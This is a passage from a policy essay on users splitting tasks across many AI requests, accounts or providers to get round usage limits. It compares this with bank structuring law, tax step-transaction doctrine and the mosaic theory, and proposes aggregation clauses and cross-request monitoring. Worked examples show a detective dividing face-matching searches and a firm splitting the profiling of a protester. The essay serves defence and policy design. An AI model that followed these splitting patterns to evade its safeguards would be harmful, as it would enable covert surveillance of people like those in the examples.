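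The critics are right about how agencies collect data, but the clause limits what people do with OpenAI's system, often after collection. Suppose an agency collects the messages of 100 foreigners, each of whom exchanges messages with 20 different Americans. It then holds messages from 2,000 Americans whom it didn't target. An analyst who types in one of their names and asks for everything about her is deliberately monitoring her, however the agency got the data. If the analyst instead asks for a summary of all the foreigners' contacts, the result also includes information on the 2,000 Americans, but the analyst can say that monitoring them wasn't the aim.

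The second analyst knew what the request would produce. Criminal lawyers distinguish intending a result from knowing it will happen, and the published clause doesn't specify whether knowledge is enough. A ban on *knowingly* using the system to monitor Americans would have covered both analysts.

If three analysts at an agency each made one of the requests about Ana, the protester, perhaps none of them deliberately tracked her, and someone would have to prove what the person who assigned the work intended. If Ana is a Brazilian student on a temporary visa, the clause probably doesn't protect her at all. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, by a former CIA lawyer, explains that "U.S. persons" covers mainly citizens and permanent residents, while "nationals" adds a very small number of people born in American Samoa and on Swains Island. Temporary visitors and undocumented immigrants belong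 to neither group. The lawyer thinks the phrase almost certainly reflects a wish to use AI to monitor undocumented immigrants.

OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement. This limit on users would be much easier to check than anyone's intentions. But the limit does not appear in the contract language OpenAI published, and Brad Carson told The Intercept he didn't believe it was in the contract.

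A clause that mostly repeats existing law can still be useful. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, procurement law professor Jessica Tillipman distinguishes what a restriction covers from who can enforce it. OpenAI generally couldn't sue over a violation of a stranger's constitutional rights, but it could treat that violation as a breach of its own contract. How quickly it could then end the agreement depends on terms that neither side has published.

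### Lawfully bought records

Samir Jain, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, described another route to surveillance in an interview with Fortune (2026). American agencies can legally buy personal information from data brokers. If they buy enough and analyse it with AI, they may in effect carry out mass surveillance without breaking any law. OpenAI says the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal, but that assurance doesn't help if the law permits every step.

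AI matters to this argument because it makes joining the records much cheaper. Suppose an agency buys location data for a million phones, and a clerk needs an hour to work out one owner's daily routine. If each clerk works 2,000 hours a year, the whole job would take 500 clerks a year. If a model can do it for one cent per phone, the whole job costs $10,000. The argument resembles the mosaic theory of privacy, which holds that a collection of facts can reveal more than the facts do separately.

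The March amendment addresses Jain's point by naming commercially acquired data. On the natural reading, an agency that uses purchased records to track a particular American would breach the clause, even if the law permits such tracking. But the clause begins with "Consistent with applicable laws", so the Pentagon could argue that it forbids only what those laws already forbid.

It remains unclear whether a purpose limit allows searches without a named target. An agency looking for foreign spies might ask which phones had visited a certain embassy. Most of the phones' owners might be Americans renewing visas, but the agency would say that it was monitoring spies. Mistakes are also a problem. In Citizen Lab's *OpenAI Blurs Its Mass Surveillance Red Line With New Pentagon Contract* (2026), the researcher Wolfie Christl warns that feeding bought data into unreliable AI systems can magnify the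 harm from errors and bias. If a system confuses an American with a foreign suspect, that American may come under close surveillance that nobody intended.

### Bans on conduct that was already illegal

Other purpose limits apply to conduct that is a crime even without AI, such as fraud. They add less to the law but are easier to enforce.

A survey of twenty jurisdictions by Schwab and colleagues suggests that lawmakers rarely plan for enforcement. It found 127 prohibitions, of which 90 concern a use of AI, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. Some are in guidance or unpassed bills, but about half of the bans on uses are in binding law. Of the 127, 56% don't mention who would notice a breach. Most of the rest either leave the regulated party to monitor itself or name nobody, and only about eight name an independent monitor. The omission is most common in the strictest bans, as 27 of the 39 absolute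 prohibitions include no means of detection.

These figures describe what the texts specify, not how often anyone catches offenders. Schwab and colleagues say that absolute bans typically appear in criminal statutes and ethics charters. A criminal statute can rely on ordinary policing and complaints, so it may not need a new monitor. Schwab and colleagues also found that bans are most common where criminal law or online safety law already provided a basis, and that the criminal statutes they studied already prohibited the same conduct when it was done without AI.

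So it matters whether a victim is likely to complain. Someone who loses money to a fraudster usually notices, and the police can trace the payment without finding out what the fraudster typed into a chatbot. But Ana may never learn that a profile of her exists. If nobody is responsible for monitoring compliance with a law against profiling her, violations would be discovered only by chance or through a leak.

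An AI company's usage policy can forbid lawful conduct, as OpenAI's does with political campaigning. These limits offer protection that the law doesn't, but the police don't enforce them, so the company has to find breaches itself, usually from users' requests alone.

### Which purposes can be proved

Prosecutors often prove purpose in court. In a burglary case, they may have to show that the intruder meant to steal, and can do so with a bag of tools, a text message or an accomplice's testimony. But an AI supplier can't search a customer's office or question its staff under oath. Whether anyone can prove a breach therefore depends on what evidence exists outside the requests and who can get it.

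| Purpose | Best evidence | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Selling an AI system for recruitment | Advertisements and manuals | Anyone |
| Defrauding someone | Messages and payments | The victim and the police |
| Screening job applicants | The employer's records about an applicant | The applicant, through a data request |
| Profiling a protester | The finished profile, or the manager's instructions | A court, or an employee who leaks them |
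| Deliberately monitoring an American | Search terms and written orders | Security-cleared staff, if the agency shows them |

The first three are the easiest to prove because someone outside the organisation sees an advertisement, loses money or doesn't get a job. CEE Legal Matters gives the example of a rejected applicant who requests their data under EU law and learns that an AI system was used in the decision. The applicant doesn't have to show what the employer was thinking, because the use itself is what matters.

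The last two are difficult because the result may stay in a private file. If the file is found, it is far better evidence than the requests that produced it, because many people have an innocent reason to translate posts or match addresses, but very few have one for a page listing a protester's home, daily routine and friends.

A supplier can make breaches of a purpose limit easier to prove by adding a procedural duty. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts* recommends letting AI companies review new uses of their systems and withdraw from bad ones. A customer that starts a new use without telling the supplier is then in breach, and nobody has to prove what an analyst intended. The supplier in the protester example could likewise require customers to record why they want to match names with home addresses. The security firm would then have to lie in writing to split the task.

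## Laws that treat a series of steps as one act

Bank customers were splitting cash deposits long before people could split requests to AI systems, and legislators and judges responded with *aggregation rules*, which treat several steps as one act. Some add up amounts. Others depend on the person's intent, which makes them harder to evade but also harder to apply fairly.

### Eight cheques for a gambling debt

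American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury, which searches the reports for money laundering and tax evasion. The threshold was still $10,000 in June 2026, when the House Financial Services Committee (2026) complained that regulators had failed to revisit it. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reported in September that the Treasury was considering an increase.

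Someone with $18,000 in cash from drug sales could try to avoid a report by making two deposits of $9,000. A bank must add up a customer's cash deposits on the same day if it knows about them, so the deposits would have to be made at different banks or on different days. Congress made this a crime, called *structuring*, in 1986. The U.S. Code section *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* now applies to anyone who divides a transaction among one or more banks "for the purpose of evading" a report. It applies even if each deposit would be lawful on its own and the money did not come from crime. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases.

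The best-known case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 on credit playing blackjack at a Nevada casino, and returned a week later with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him it had to report cash payments above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque, which a bank issues and guarantees, without a report. It lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks. Ratzlaf bought cheques for $9,500 each from different banks and used them to pay off $76,000. At some banks he and his wife asked for one cheque each, but cancelled when staff told them that two would trigger a report.

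Ratzlaf admitted splitting the money to avoid the reports, but argued that prosecutors also had to prove he knew this was illegal. The law at the time punished only people who broke it "willfully". The Court agreed with him by five votes to four. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that structuring is "not inevitably nefarious". She gave the examples of a business owner who takes $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once, to reduce the risk of a tax audit, and someone who fears that the bank's reports will attract burglars.

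Ginsburg also pointed out that people often split transactions lawfully to avoid a tax or a rule. An 1862 law taxed cheques of $20 or more, and the Court accepted in 1873 that a person could escape the tax by writing two cheques for $10. In 1994 many Americans gave a relative $10,000 on 31 December and another $10,000 the next day, which kept each gift within that year's tax-free allowance.

Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting, thought Ratzlaf had enough warning, because anyone guilty of structuring already knows that the law regulates large cash transactions and has set out to keep information from the government. But customers can know about the bank's duty to report without knowing that they have a duty of their own. The Treasury had considered making banks tell their customers about the ban, but dropped the idea.

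The U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring* reports that prosecutors then had to drop many pending cases because investigators had generally not collected evidence of what suspects knew about the law. People already convicted asked the courts to reopen their cases. Congress removed the willfulness requirement in September 1994, eight months after the decision. Since then, prosecutors have had to prove only that the defendant meant to avoid the report. The change made people like Ratzlaf easier to convict, but it also removed the protection the Court had given Ginsburg's business owner.

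### Jewellers, restaurants and petrol stations

A shop whose insurance covers only $10,000 in cash has a good reason to deposit $9,500 each time it collects that much. Its bank records will look just like those of a drug dealer who keeps deposits small to avoid having them reported.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) often failed to tell such people apart. Its watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), examined a sample of structuring cases in which agents had mostly used civil forfeiture, a procedure for taking property without convicting its owner. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017) reports that the money was legal in 91% of the 278 investigations where TIGTA could determine its source. The owners ran businesses such as jewellery shops, restaurants and petrol stations. Agents generally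 seized the money because of the deposit pattern and asked questions afterwards. In 54 cases the owners gave reasonable explanations for keeping deposits below $10,000, and in most of these TIGTA found no evidence that anyone had checked the explanations.

These 91% of owners may still have broken the law, since structuring legal money is also an offence and some of them may have been hiding income from the IRS. But the official aim of the forfeiture programme was to break up criminal enterprises, and most of the people it affected didn't appear to be running one. This was partly because the Department of Justice had encouraged "quick hits", in which agents seized property and settled quickly, over slower investigations of drug trafficking. Deposit patterns are easy to find, so agents who want fast results will tend to rely on them as evidence.

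In October 2014 the IRS decided to pursue only illegally earned money in structuring cases, barring exceptional circumstances. It later invited about 1,800 owners to ask for their money back. In 2019 Congress passed a law placing a similar restriction on IRS seizures.

### Three ways to join the steps

Tax judges have a gentler way of dealing with split transactions, called the *step transaction doctrine*. The Tax Court described a typical case in 1982. A taxpayer wants to get from A to D, and stops at B and C only because the detour lowers the tax. The court can ignore the stops and tax the direct journey, so the taxpayer owes what they would have owed without the detour. The Tax Adviser's *A walk through the step-transaction doctrine* (2021) sets out three tests that courts use to decide whether to do this:

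- **End result.** The steps were parts of a single plan from the outset, aimed at the final result.
- **Mutual interdependence.** The steps depended on each other so closely that one would have been fruitless without the rest.
- **Binding commitment.** When the taxpayer took the first step, there was already a binding commitment to take the later ones.

Suppose a face-matching service accepts footage from at most ten cameras per request, to prevent customers from following people across a city. Viktor, a private detective, has signed a contract to tell a client everywhere that a woman called Lena went last Saturday. He makes four requests:

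1. Find Lena in footage from ten cameras in the old town.
2. Find her in footage from ten cameras around the station.
3. Find her in footage from ten cameras near the river.
4. Merge the three lists of sightings into one timeline.

If the service treats these as one request, it covers 30 cameras and breaks the limit.

Under the end-result test, it does. Viktor planned the timeline before sending the first request, and his contract proves it.

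The result under the interdependence test is less certain. The fourth request is pointless without the other three, but each search is useful by itself. If the first shows Lena entering a clinic at eleven o'clock, the client has learned something even if Viktor stops there. A judge could therefore treat the three searches as separate acts, none of which breaks the limit alone.

Under the binding-commitment test, the requests count as one act because Viktor had promised the client the whole timeline. They would count separately if he were Lena's former partner acting alone, since nobody can be legally bound to stalk someone. The table shows how the results change with the facts.

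| Who sends the four requests | End result | Interdependence | Binding commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detective who has promised a client the timeline | One act | Probably separate | One act |
| A stalker who planned all four | One act | Probably separate | Separate |
| A stalker whose plan nobody can prove, if the searches return only anonymous codes that request 4 links to Lena | Not proved | One act | Separate |
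| Someone who decides on each search after seeing the last result | Separate | Probably separate | Separate |

The person in the last row ends up with the same timeline as the others, yet all three tests would probably allow it. The Tax Court accepted a comparable defence in *Weikel* (1986), where a taxpayer formed a company and later exchanged its shares for those of a publicly held one. The court declined to treat the steps as one because the two sides were still negotiating when the taxpayer formed the company and the final deal wasn't yet clear.

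A plan is also not always enough for a court to treat several steps as one. In *Esmark* (1988), the Tax Court refused to merge the steps of a deal designed partly to save tax, because each step had lasting economic consequences of its own. One could reasonably argue that the three searches for Lena should also be treated separately.

Grossberg (2018), in *Attacking Tax Shelters*, argues that courts should replace all three tests. One difficulty is that business dealings often have no clear beginning or end, so any division of them is partly artificial. The same is true of a company's daily use of a face-matching service. Grossberg would use one test for unrelated parties, based on the contract law of offer and acceptance, and another for related parties, based on economic reality. Someone who controls both sides of a deal can change their mind at any time, so formal commitments between the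 two sides mean little. A lone AI user is an extreme case because there is no other side, so it makes more sense to look at what the user actually obtained than to look for a promise.

### Weisbach's argument for a vague rule on top

The step transaction doctrine works as an anti-abuse rule that stops taxpayers from using detailed rules to defeat the purpose of those rules. Weisbach argued in a 1999 article, "Formalism in the Tax Law", that adding a vague rule makes the law simpler, although lawyers often assume it makes the law more complicated.

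Any simple rule gives the wrong answer in a few unusual cases. A lawmaker can ignore those cases while they stay rare, because a special provision for each would cost more than it saved. But when taxpayers' advisers notice that an odd transaction saves tax, they start selling it, and it becomes common. Without an anti-abuse rule, the lawmaker has to foresee these transactions and write a provision for each, and someone can exploit the limits of each provision. An anti-abuse rule denies the tax saving to people who copy the odd transaction on purpose, so it stays rare and the detailed rules can be short.

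The ten-camera limit shows how this might work for AI. Without an anti-abuse rule, the provider would have to write separate provisions about second accounts, searches on successive days, still pictures taken from video, footage from several cameras edited into one file, and any other method customers might think of. Suppose there are 15 such methods and each provision costs $20,000 to research and write, for a total of $300,000. A single sentence against dividing searches to avoid the limit costs $20,000, plus $1,000 for each dispute about what it means, so it is cheaper if it causes fewer than 280 disputes. This approach also fits Kaplow's advice to use rules for frequent conduct and standards for rare conduct, since the camera limit covers ordinary use and the sentence is needed only for the rarer attempts to avoid it.

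Treating a series of steps as one act makes it harder for people to predict how the law will apply to them. Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1934 that anyone may arrange their affairs to keep their taxes as low as possible, but that right is hard to use if an official can later decide that the arrangement doesn't count. Nielsen's *Textualism Without Tax Shelters* describes a court that took this objection seriously. In *Summa Holdings* (2017), a family had combined two unrelated parts of the tax code, one about exports and one about retirement accounts, to get a benefit that Congress had perhaps never intended. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let them keep it because the code allowed each step. The judges warned that accusations of tax avoidance can turn into "efforts at text avoidance", meaning attempts to get around what the law says.

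Two years later the same court did recast another family's transaction. It explained that judges may use anti-abuse doctrines to decide what really happened, but not to change what the law means. This distinction would help an AI provider less than it seems to, because everyone may agree that Viktor sent three searches of ten cameras each and still disagree about whether "per request" allows that.

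In *The Substantive Canons of Tax Law*, Choi (2019) blames some of the inconsistency on courts framing these doctrines as lists of factors that leave out the statute at issue. Choi would treat the doctrines as presumptions instead. A court would start by assuming that the scheme fails, and the taxpayer could rebut this by showing that the statute's text or purpose allows it.

An anti-abuse rule also gives power to whoever applies it. TIGTA found that structuring cases with very similar facts ended differently, even though structuring is much more clearly defined than "abuse". That power is usually one-sided. The tax authority may look past the form of a transaction to its substance, but a taxpayer who chose the wrong form normally can't. Likewise, an AI provider could decide that 30-second clips amount to a live feed, but a pool operator using a live feed to detect drowning couldn't argue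 that the feed is harmless in substance.

Levmore (1999), in *Double Blind Lawmaking and Other Comments on Formalism in the Tax Law*, replies to Weisbach that one-way rules are not unusual. An airline can give away the seat of a passenger who checks in late, but owes the passenger nothing when the plane is late. Levmore thinks most taxpayers would accept a one-way tax rule, because few would gain enough from a two-way rule to make up for the higher tax rates it would require. The airline's rule also contains a *safe harbour*, a zone in which people can be certain of their position. Someone who checks in 15 minutes early keeps the seat, but someone who arrives later might lose it. Safe harbours answer much of the complaint about uncertainty, because cautious people can stay inside them.

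Levmore also suggests an odder remedy, which would suit software well. The government could announce that a lower tax rate applies to assets held for some minimum time between three months and five years, and reveal the exact minimum only after the tax year ends. Taxpayers couldn't design a transaction to barely qualify, but anyone who held an asset for five years would be sure of the lower rate. An AI provider could similarly promise never to question searches covering ten cameras or fewer, and keep secret the total at which it starts asking questions. Honest customers who don't want to be questioned might then search less than they need to. Levmore notes that drivers facing a huge fine at 56 miles per hour, and unsure of their speedometers, may drive at 45.

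### When watching becomes a search

Tax doctrine works poorly for someone who decides on each search as they go, because it mostly relies on plans and promises. The mosaic theory in American privacy law depends instead on how much the pieces reveal together. It grew out of the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, under which police usually need a warrant for a "search". Watching a car on a public road isn't a search, because anyone could see the car.

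In the case that became *United States v. Jones*, police put a GPS tracker on a suspect's car and recorded its movements for 28 days without a valid warrant. A federal appeals court in Washington held in 2010 that this was a search, because a stranger might see any one of the journeys but nobody would see all of them, and together they reveal things that no single journey does. Someone who sees a woman visit a gynaecologist once learns little about her, but if they also see her go to a baby shop a few weeks later, they might infer that she is pregnant.

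The Supreme Court upheld the result in 2012, but its majority relied on police having physically attached a device to the car. Five of the nine justices wrote or joined separate opinions sympathetic to the idea that long tracking can be a search even when police attach nothing. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police had obtained 127 days of location records from a suspect's phone company. The Court held that getting seven days of such records is a search, and did not decide whether a shorter period would be.

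An appeals court used similar reasoning in 2021 to rule against police in Baltimore, whose planes photographed most of the city in daylight. Each person appeared only as a dot, and the tracks broke off every night. But officers could connect one day's track to the next with other information, such as where someone lived, so the court held that using the pictures was a search despite the nightly gaps.

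Orin Kerr, a law professor, argued in 2012 that courts should reject the theory because it raises too many questions that they can't answer well, such as how many days of watching are too many, whether police start again from zero if they pause for a week, and whether one agency's watching counts towards another's total. Time is also a crude measure of what a mosaic reveals, because thirty cameras can show more about Lena in one day than a single camera outside her office would in a month.

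A search made up of many steps may have no definite beginning. If watching someone for 28 days is a search but watching them for one day isn't, police who did nothing wrong on the first day may have carried out an illegal search by the last, and a judge has to decide whether the early evidence is tainted too. An AI provider has a simpler problem. It can't take back results it has already delivered, so it has to act on the request that takes the total past the limit.

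The mosaic theory applies only to the government, but a private company can use its central idea by adding up what a customer has learned about one person. That would detect the user whom all three tax tests miss.

### A clause for the ten-camera limit

An aggregation rule for the face-matching service could combine these approaches. In plain words, it might read:

1. We add together all your searches for the same face in footage from the same seven days. This includes searches by your staff, your contractors and any other accounts you use.
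2. If the total is ten cameras or fewer, you are within the limit.
3. If a search would take the total above ten, we will tell you about this rule and hold the result until you explain why you need it. A member of our staff will reply within one working day.
4. We will assume that searches above ten are an attempt to follow someone across a city, unless your explanation gives us good reason to think otherwise.
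5. In an emergency you can have the result at once, but you must send the explanation within 24 hours.
6. Once we have told you about this rule, you may not divide searches in order to avoid it, whether here or with another service. Dividing work for other reasons is not a breach, and we will not treat the pattern of your searches as proof by itself.

The first point requires only counting, which software can do without information about anyone's intentions. The second is a safe harbour, and the fourth is a presumption like the one Choi proposes. The fifth resembles the EU's rule for urgent live identification by police. The sixth is the structuring offence with *Ratzlaf*'s protection restored. Prosecutors had trouble proving what customers knew, but a website can show a notice and record that the customer saw it at almost no cost.

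Viktor's first search goes through. The second brings the total to 20 cameras, so the service holds the result and asks for a reason. The same happens to the stalker and to the person who never had a plan.

Suppose an honest customer, a museum with 24 cameras, is looking for a man who walked off with a visitor's handbag. Three guards each look after one wing, so each uploads footage from eight cameras and searches for the man's face. The second guard's search brings the total to 16 cameras, and the service holds the result. The museum's manager writes two sentences about the theft, and the reviewer releases the result because nobody is following the man across a city. The museum has lost some time but hasn't broken any rule.

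If the manager had instead told the guards to search eight cameras each because the service rejects more than ten, thinking the limit was about file size, she would have divided the work to get under the limit, just as Ginsburg's business owner divided her cash. Under the structuring law as it has stood since 1994, that purpose would be enough for a violation. She would not be in breach of the clause, because nobody had yet told her about the rule. She would be in breach if she read the notice and then opened a second account for the other guards.

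A hospital group searching six sites for a confused patient is a harder case, because it really is following someone across a city, without consent and for a good reason. The emergency route lets the group get the result in time, but a reviewer still has to judge its explanation afterwards, and two reviewers might disagree. Better drafting can reduce this discretion, but a clause that removed it entirely would have to list every good reason in advance, which Weisbach's argument was meant to avoid.

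The clause's effect on honest customers depends on what the provider does when the count passes ten. Suppose this happens to 1,000 customers a month, 20 of whom are following someone. If the provider suspended all 1,000 on the pattern alone, as IRS agents did when they seized money, it would wrongly punish 980 customers to stop 20. If it instead asked for an explanation that takes five minutes to write, the honest customers would lose about 82 hours a month in total. Paying a reviewer $30 an hour to spend ten minutes on each case would cost the provider $5,000 a month. Some of the 20 would lie and get their results, but there would be a written record of the lie.

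The others may take the second search to a different company. Point 6 forbids this, just as the structuring law forbade Ratzlaf from splitting his payment among several banks. But each bank that sold Ratzlaf a cheque saw only one payment of $9,500, and each company would likewise see only a search of ten cameras.

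## Who can see the whole task

In July 2002 somebody emailed FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports on cash, about a customer of a money transfer company. The customer had given $7,000 in cash to each of two of the company's agents on the same day. Neither agent knew about the other payment, but the company knew about both. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Reporting*, the ruling that answered the email, made the company responsible for reporting because only the company knew the total had passed $10,000.

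An aggregation rule can work only if someone holds records of all the steps. The table shows who could hold them in the case of Ana, the protester, where the security firm profiles her by using AI to translate her posts, match names with addresses and condense notes.

| Where the firm sends its three requests | Who could connect them | Nearest equivalent in banking |
|---|---|---|
| One account | The supplier, if it keeps the requests | Deposits at one branch |
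| Three accounts with one supplier | The supplier, if it also knows who is behind the accounts | Deposits at several branches |
| Three suppliers | The suppliers, if they share information | Deposits at several banks |
| Three suppliers that answer to one regulator | The regulator, if it can demand their records | Reports to FinCEN |
| A downloaded model on the firm's own computer | Nobody outside the firm | Cash in a safe at home |

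### How banks connect deposits

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, a bank must add up same-day cash deposits across all its American branches, but only those it knows belong together. Banks therefore have little reason to find out which deposits do, and they differ in how hard they try. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by GAO, Congress's audit office, describes a large bank that starts identifying people at $500 in cash, in case they come back the same day. Some banks identify people for every cash transaction, while three large banks do so only above $10,000.

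Banks use judgement, rather than a daily total, to decide when to file a suspicious activity report. They have to file one when a customer's transactions look like money laundering or certain other crimes. A series of deposits that seems designed to stay below $10,000 can be enough, even if the deposits are weeks apart.

If the deposits go to different banks, each bank may see nothing odd. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets registered financial institutions tell each other about suspected money laundering or terrorism, and protects them from lawsuits for doing so. In June 2026 FinCEN extended its guidance to suspected fraud, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud*. A bank may even contact one with no known connection to the customer, as McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)* explains, but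 someone at one bank still has to become suspicious first.

Section 314(a) of the same Act lets investigators who already have a suspect ask thousands of institutions, through FinCEN, whether they have dealt with that person. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports that investigators asked about 6,883 subjects that year and got 64,259 matches, or about nine per subject. Investigators can connect transactions at different banks this way without a central record of everybody's accounts, but they find only what the banks have kept.

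### What the reports yield and what they cost

FinCEN received 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2025. IRS criminal investigators opened 11.7% of that year's investigations because of a report from a bank or another filer. About 104 of every 1,000 investigations began with a suspicious activity report, and about 11 began with a cash report. Cash reports therefore started about a tenth as many investigations as suspicious activity reports did, even though FinCEN received more than four times as many of them.

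Cash reports may be more useful as an archive. In two-thirds of the new IRS investigations, the main suspect was linked to at least one report. That doesn't prove the reports helped, because people who run cash businesses generate them whether or not they cheat on their taxes. In a FinCEN survey of about 1,400 people who search the reports, 90% said the data helped them find new leads, but FinCEN warns that the low response rate may make the results less useful.

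Financial institutions filed about 167 million cash reports in the ten years to 2023. GAO found that law enforcement agencies opened only about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's own portal, though some agencies also read copies on their own systems. If the reporting threshold, set in 1972, had kept up with inflation, it would have reached about $72,880 by 2023, and banks would have filed at least 90% fewer reports in each of those ten years. ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025) describes a bill that would raise the threshold to $30,000.

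There is less recorded evidence of sharing between banks. About 65,000 suspicious activity reports mentioned section 314(b) in 2025, or 1.4% of the total, and they came from fewer than a quarter of the institutions registered to share. These figures undercount the benefit, because a call that clears an innocent customer may never appear in a report.

Members of Congress put the financial sector's annual cost of complying with these laws at $59 billion, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). That is about $2,000 for each of the nearly 29 million reports of all kinds that FinCEN received, though the money also pays for identity checks, training and software.

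A similar system for AI could produce even more reports. A face-matching service that ran 100,000 searches a day and reported each one to a regulator would send 36.5 million reports a year, more than FinCEN receives in total. Reporting only suspicious use would produce far fewer, but someone at the service would have to see enough of a task to become suspicious.

### Contracts that forbid keeping records

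Some AI companies offer business customers "zero data retention" contracts, under which the company doesn't keep the customer's requests or the model's answers after processing them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the existing safety checks for these customers assess each interaction separately. If such a customer splits a task across interactions, the company can't connect the steps, even if it wants to.

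From 9 June 2026, Anthropic kept requests to its most capable models, and the models' answers, for 30 days, even for customers who had previously had zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says this was because espionage and extortion campaigns may show up only across many requests. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that businesses pushed back because the policy made it hard to use the models with sensitive information. On 19 August, OpenAI promised to keep offering zero retention, and less than two weeks later Anthropic announced an alternative to its rule. In November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still gave 30 days as the default, with a temporary exemption for eligible firms.

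Both companies are now introducing systems that look for misuse across a customer's requests while the records stay in storage that the customer controls. The systems differ in who is notified. OpenAI will receive the type and severity of the suspected misuse, but not the content, which it can use to decide whether to act against the customer. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says warnings will go directly to the customer, whose own staff will investigate.

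Anthropic's arrangement makes sense if a thief has stolen a bank's password, because the bank wants to know and can stop the thief. It makes much less sense for the firm profiling Ana, since the warning might go to the manager who ordered the profile. OpenAI could act against the firm, but without seeing the content it might not be able to tell the firm from Ana's lawyer. Anthropic's system might not flag the profile at all, because the examples given of what it will look for are cyberattacks, biological weapons and stolen credentials, and a page about a protester's daily routine is none of these.

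### Knowing who the customer is

Even a supplier that keeps every request can't combine those from a customer's different accounts unless it knows who owns the accounts. OpenAI strictly checks the identity of people who want its most sensitive cybersecurity capabilities. They must show government identification and pass a check like those banks use, and since 1 September 2026 individual members have also needed a login key stored on a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI also considers what applicants plan to do. It says members may not extend their access to their own customers, which keeps people OpenAI hasn't checked from using the capabilities through a member.

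These checks protect capabilities that can be dangerous in a single step. The firm needs only translation, address matching and summarising, which nobody lists as dangerous. A supplier could demand identification from everyone, but then a student would have to show a passport to get a poem translated, so that the supplier could spot the rare customer who is profiling a protester.

### Sharing between AI companies

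The closest thing the AI industry has to section 314(b) is an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, members have agreed since March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities unique to the most advanced AI. Meserole (2026), the Forum's director, lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

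OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have used the Forum to detect copying of their models, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee how this copying works: the copier asks a model questions and trains another model on the answers. This is a split task because each question can be ordinary even though together they help build a competitor.

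So AI companies can work together to connect the steps of a split task, at least when they are the victims. They have less reason to in Ana's case, because she isn't their customer and nothing about the profile is unique to advanced AI. The company that matched the names with addresses also probably isn't a Forum member.

### Models on the user's own computer

If the firm downloads a model and runs it in its own office, no provider receives its requests, so retention rules, identity checks and sharing agreements have no effect.

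Banking law has the same problem with cash kept in a safe, and deals with it by requiring reports when large amounts are spent or moved across the border. Businesses must report receiving more than $10,000 in cash, and they filed about 420,000 of these reports in fiscal year 2025. People who moved large sums across the border filed another 132,000.

The equivalent for AI is a step the user can't do alone. The firm has to buy its list of addresses, so the law could make the seller keep a record and ask what the list is for. A stalker who matches faces at home needs footage from other people's cameras, and their owners can refuse. These checks don't depend on who made the model or where it runs, but they fail when the user already has everything the task requires, as the firm does with Ana's public posts.

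### Regulating the company

A duty to keep records and connect them could fall on the company that develops the AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate that company instead of its models or their uses. In their sample wording, the law applies to anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced general-purpose systems.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies to try splitting too. A developer might spread its spending over several subsidiaries so that none reaches $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, for example by asking who controls them. They also think such tricks would be easy to spot because there are only five to ten American firms at the frontier.

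One of their examples is relevant to split tasks, though their proposal isn't about users who split them. A developer has a highly capable model that lacks dangerous biological data, and a weaker model that has some. Each may be fairly safe alone, but the two together are not. A regulator that examines one model at a time would miss this, while one that examines the whole company might catch it. The same is true of a user who takes one model's answers to the other.

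The law could also require these companies to keep records for a minimum time and look for misuse across accounts. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave the duties open, from simple disclosure to inspections as strict as those of nuclear plants. Under voluntary policies, zero retention became a selling point in the summer of 2026, and Anthropic softened its rule. A common legal minimum would prevent companies from winning customers by keeping fewer records than their rivals.

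The regulator probably couldn't watch for split tasks itself. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that regulators who check only from time to time are poorly equipped to oversee AI agents or step in when necessary. An inspector could more realistically check whether the company looks for split tasks and what it does when it finds one.

The proposal would do little about most of the examples of tracking and profiling, though. Ball and Ramakrishnan expressly leave aside narrow systems such as facial recognition, and a company that matches faces is unlikely to spend $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI. A large developer would still see only its own customers, unless the law also required developers to share information. If dangerous capabilities spread to cheaper models, they admit that "we do not have any very good answer". Strict limits on possessing such models would threaten personal liberty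 and might not work without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

### Privacy

A face-matching service can detect that somebody has searched for Lena on 30 cameras only if it records whom its customers search for. If it also keeps the results, this safeguard against surveillance creates a record of where Lena went, which a thief or a curious employee could use to follow her.

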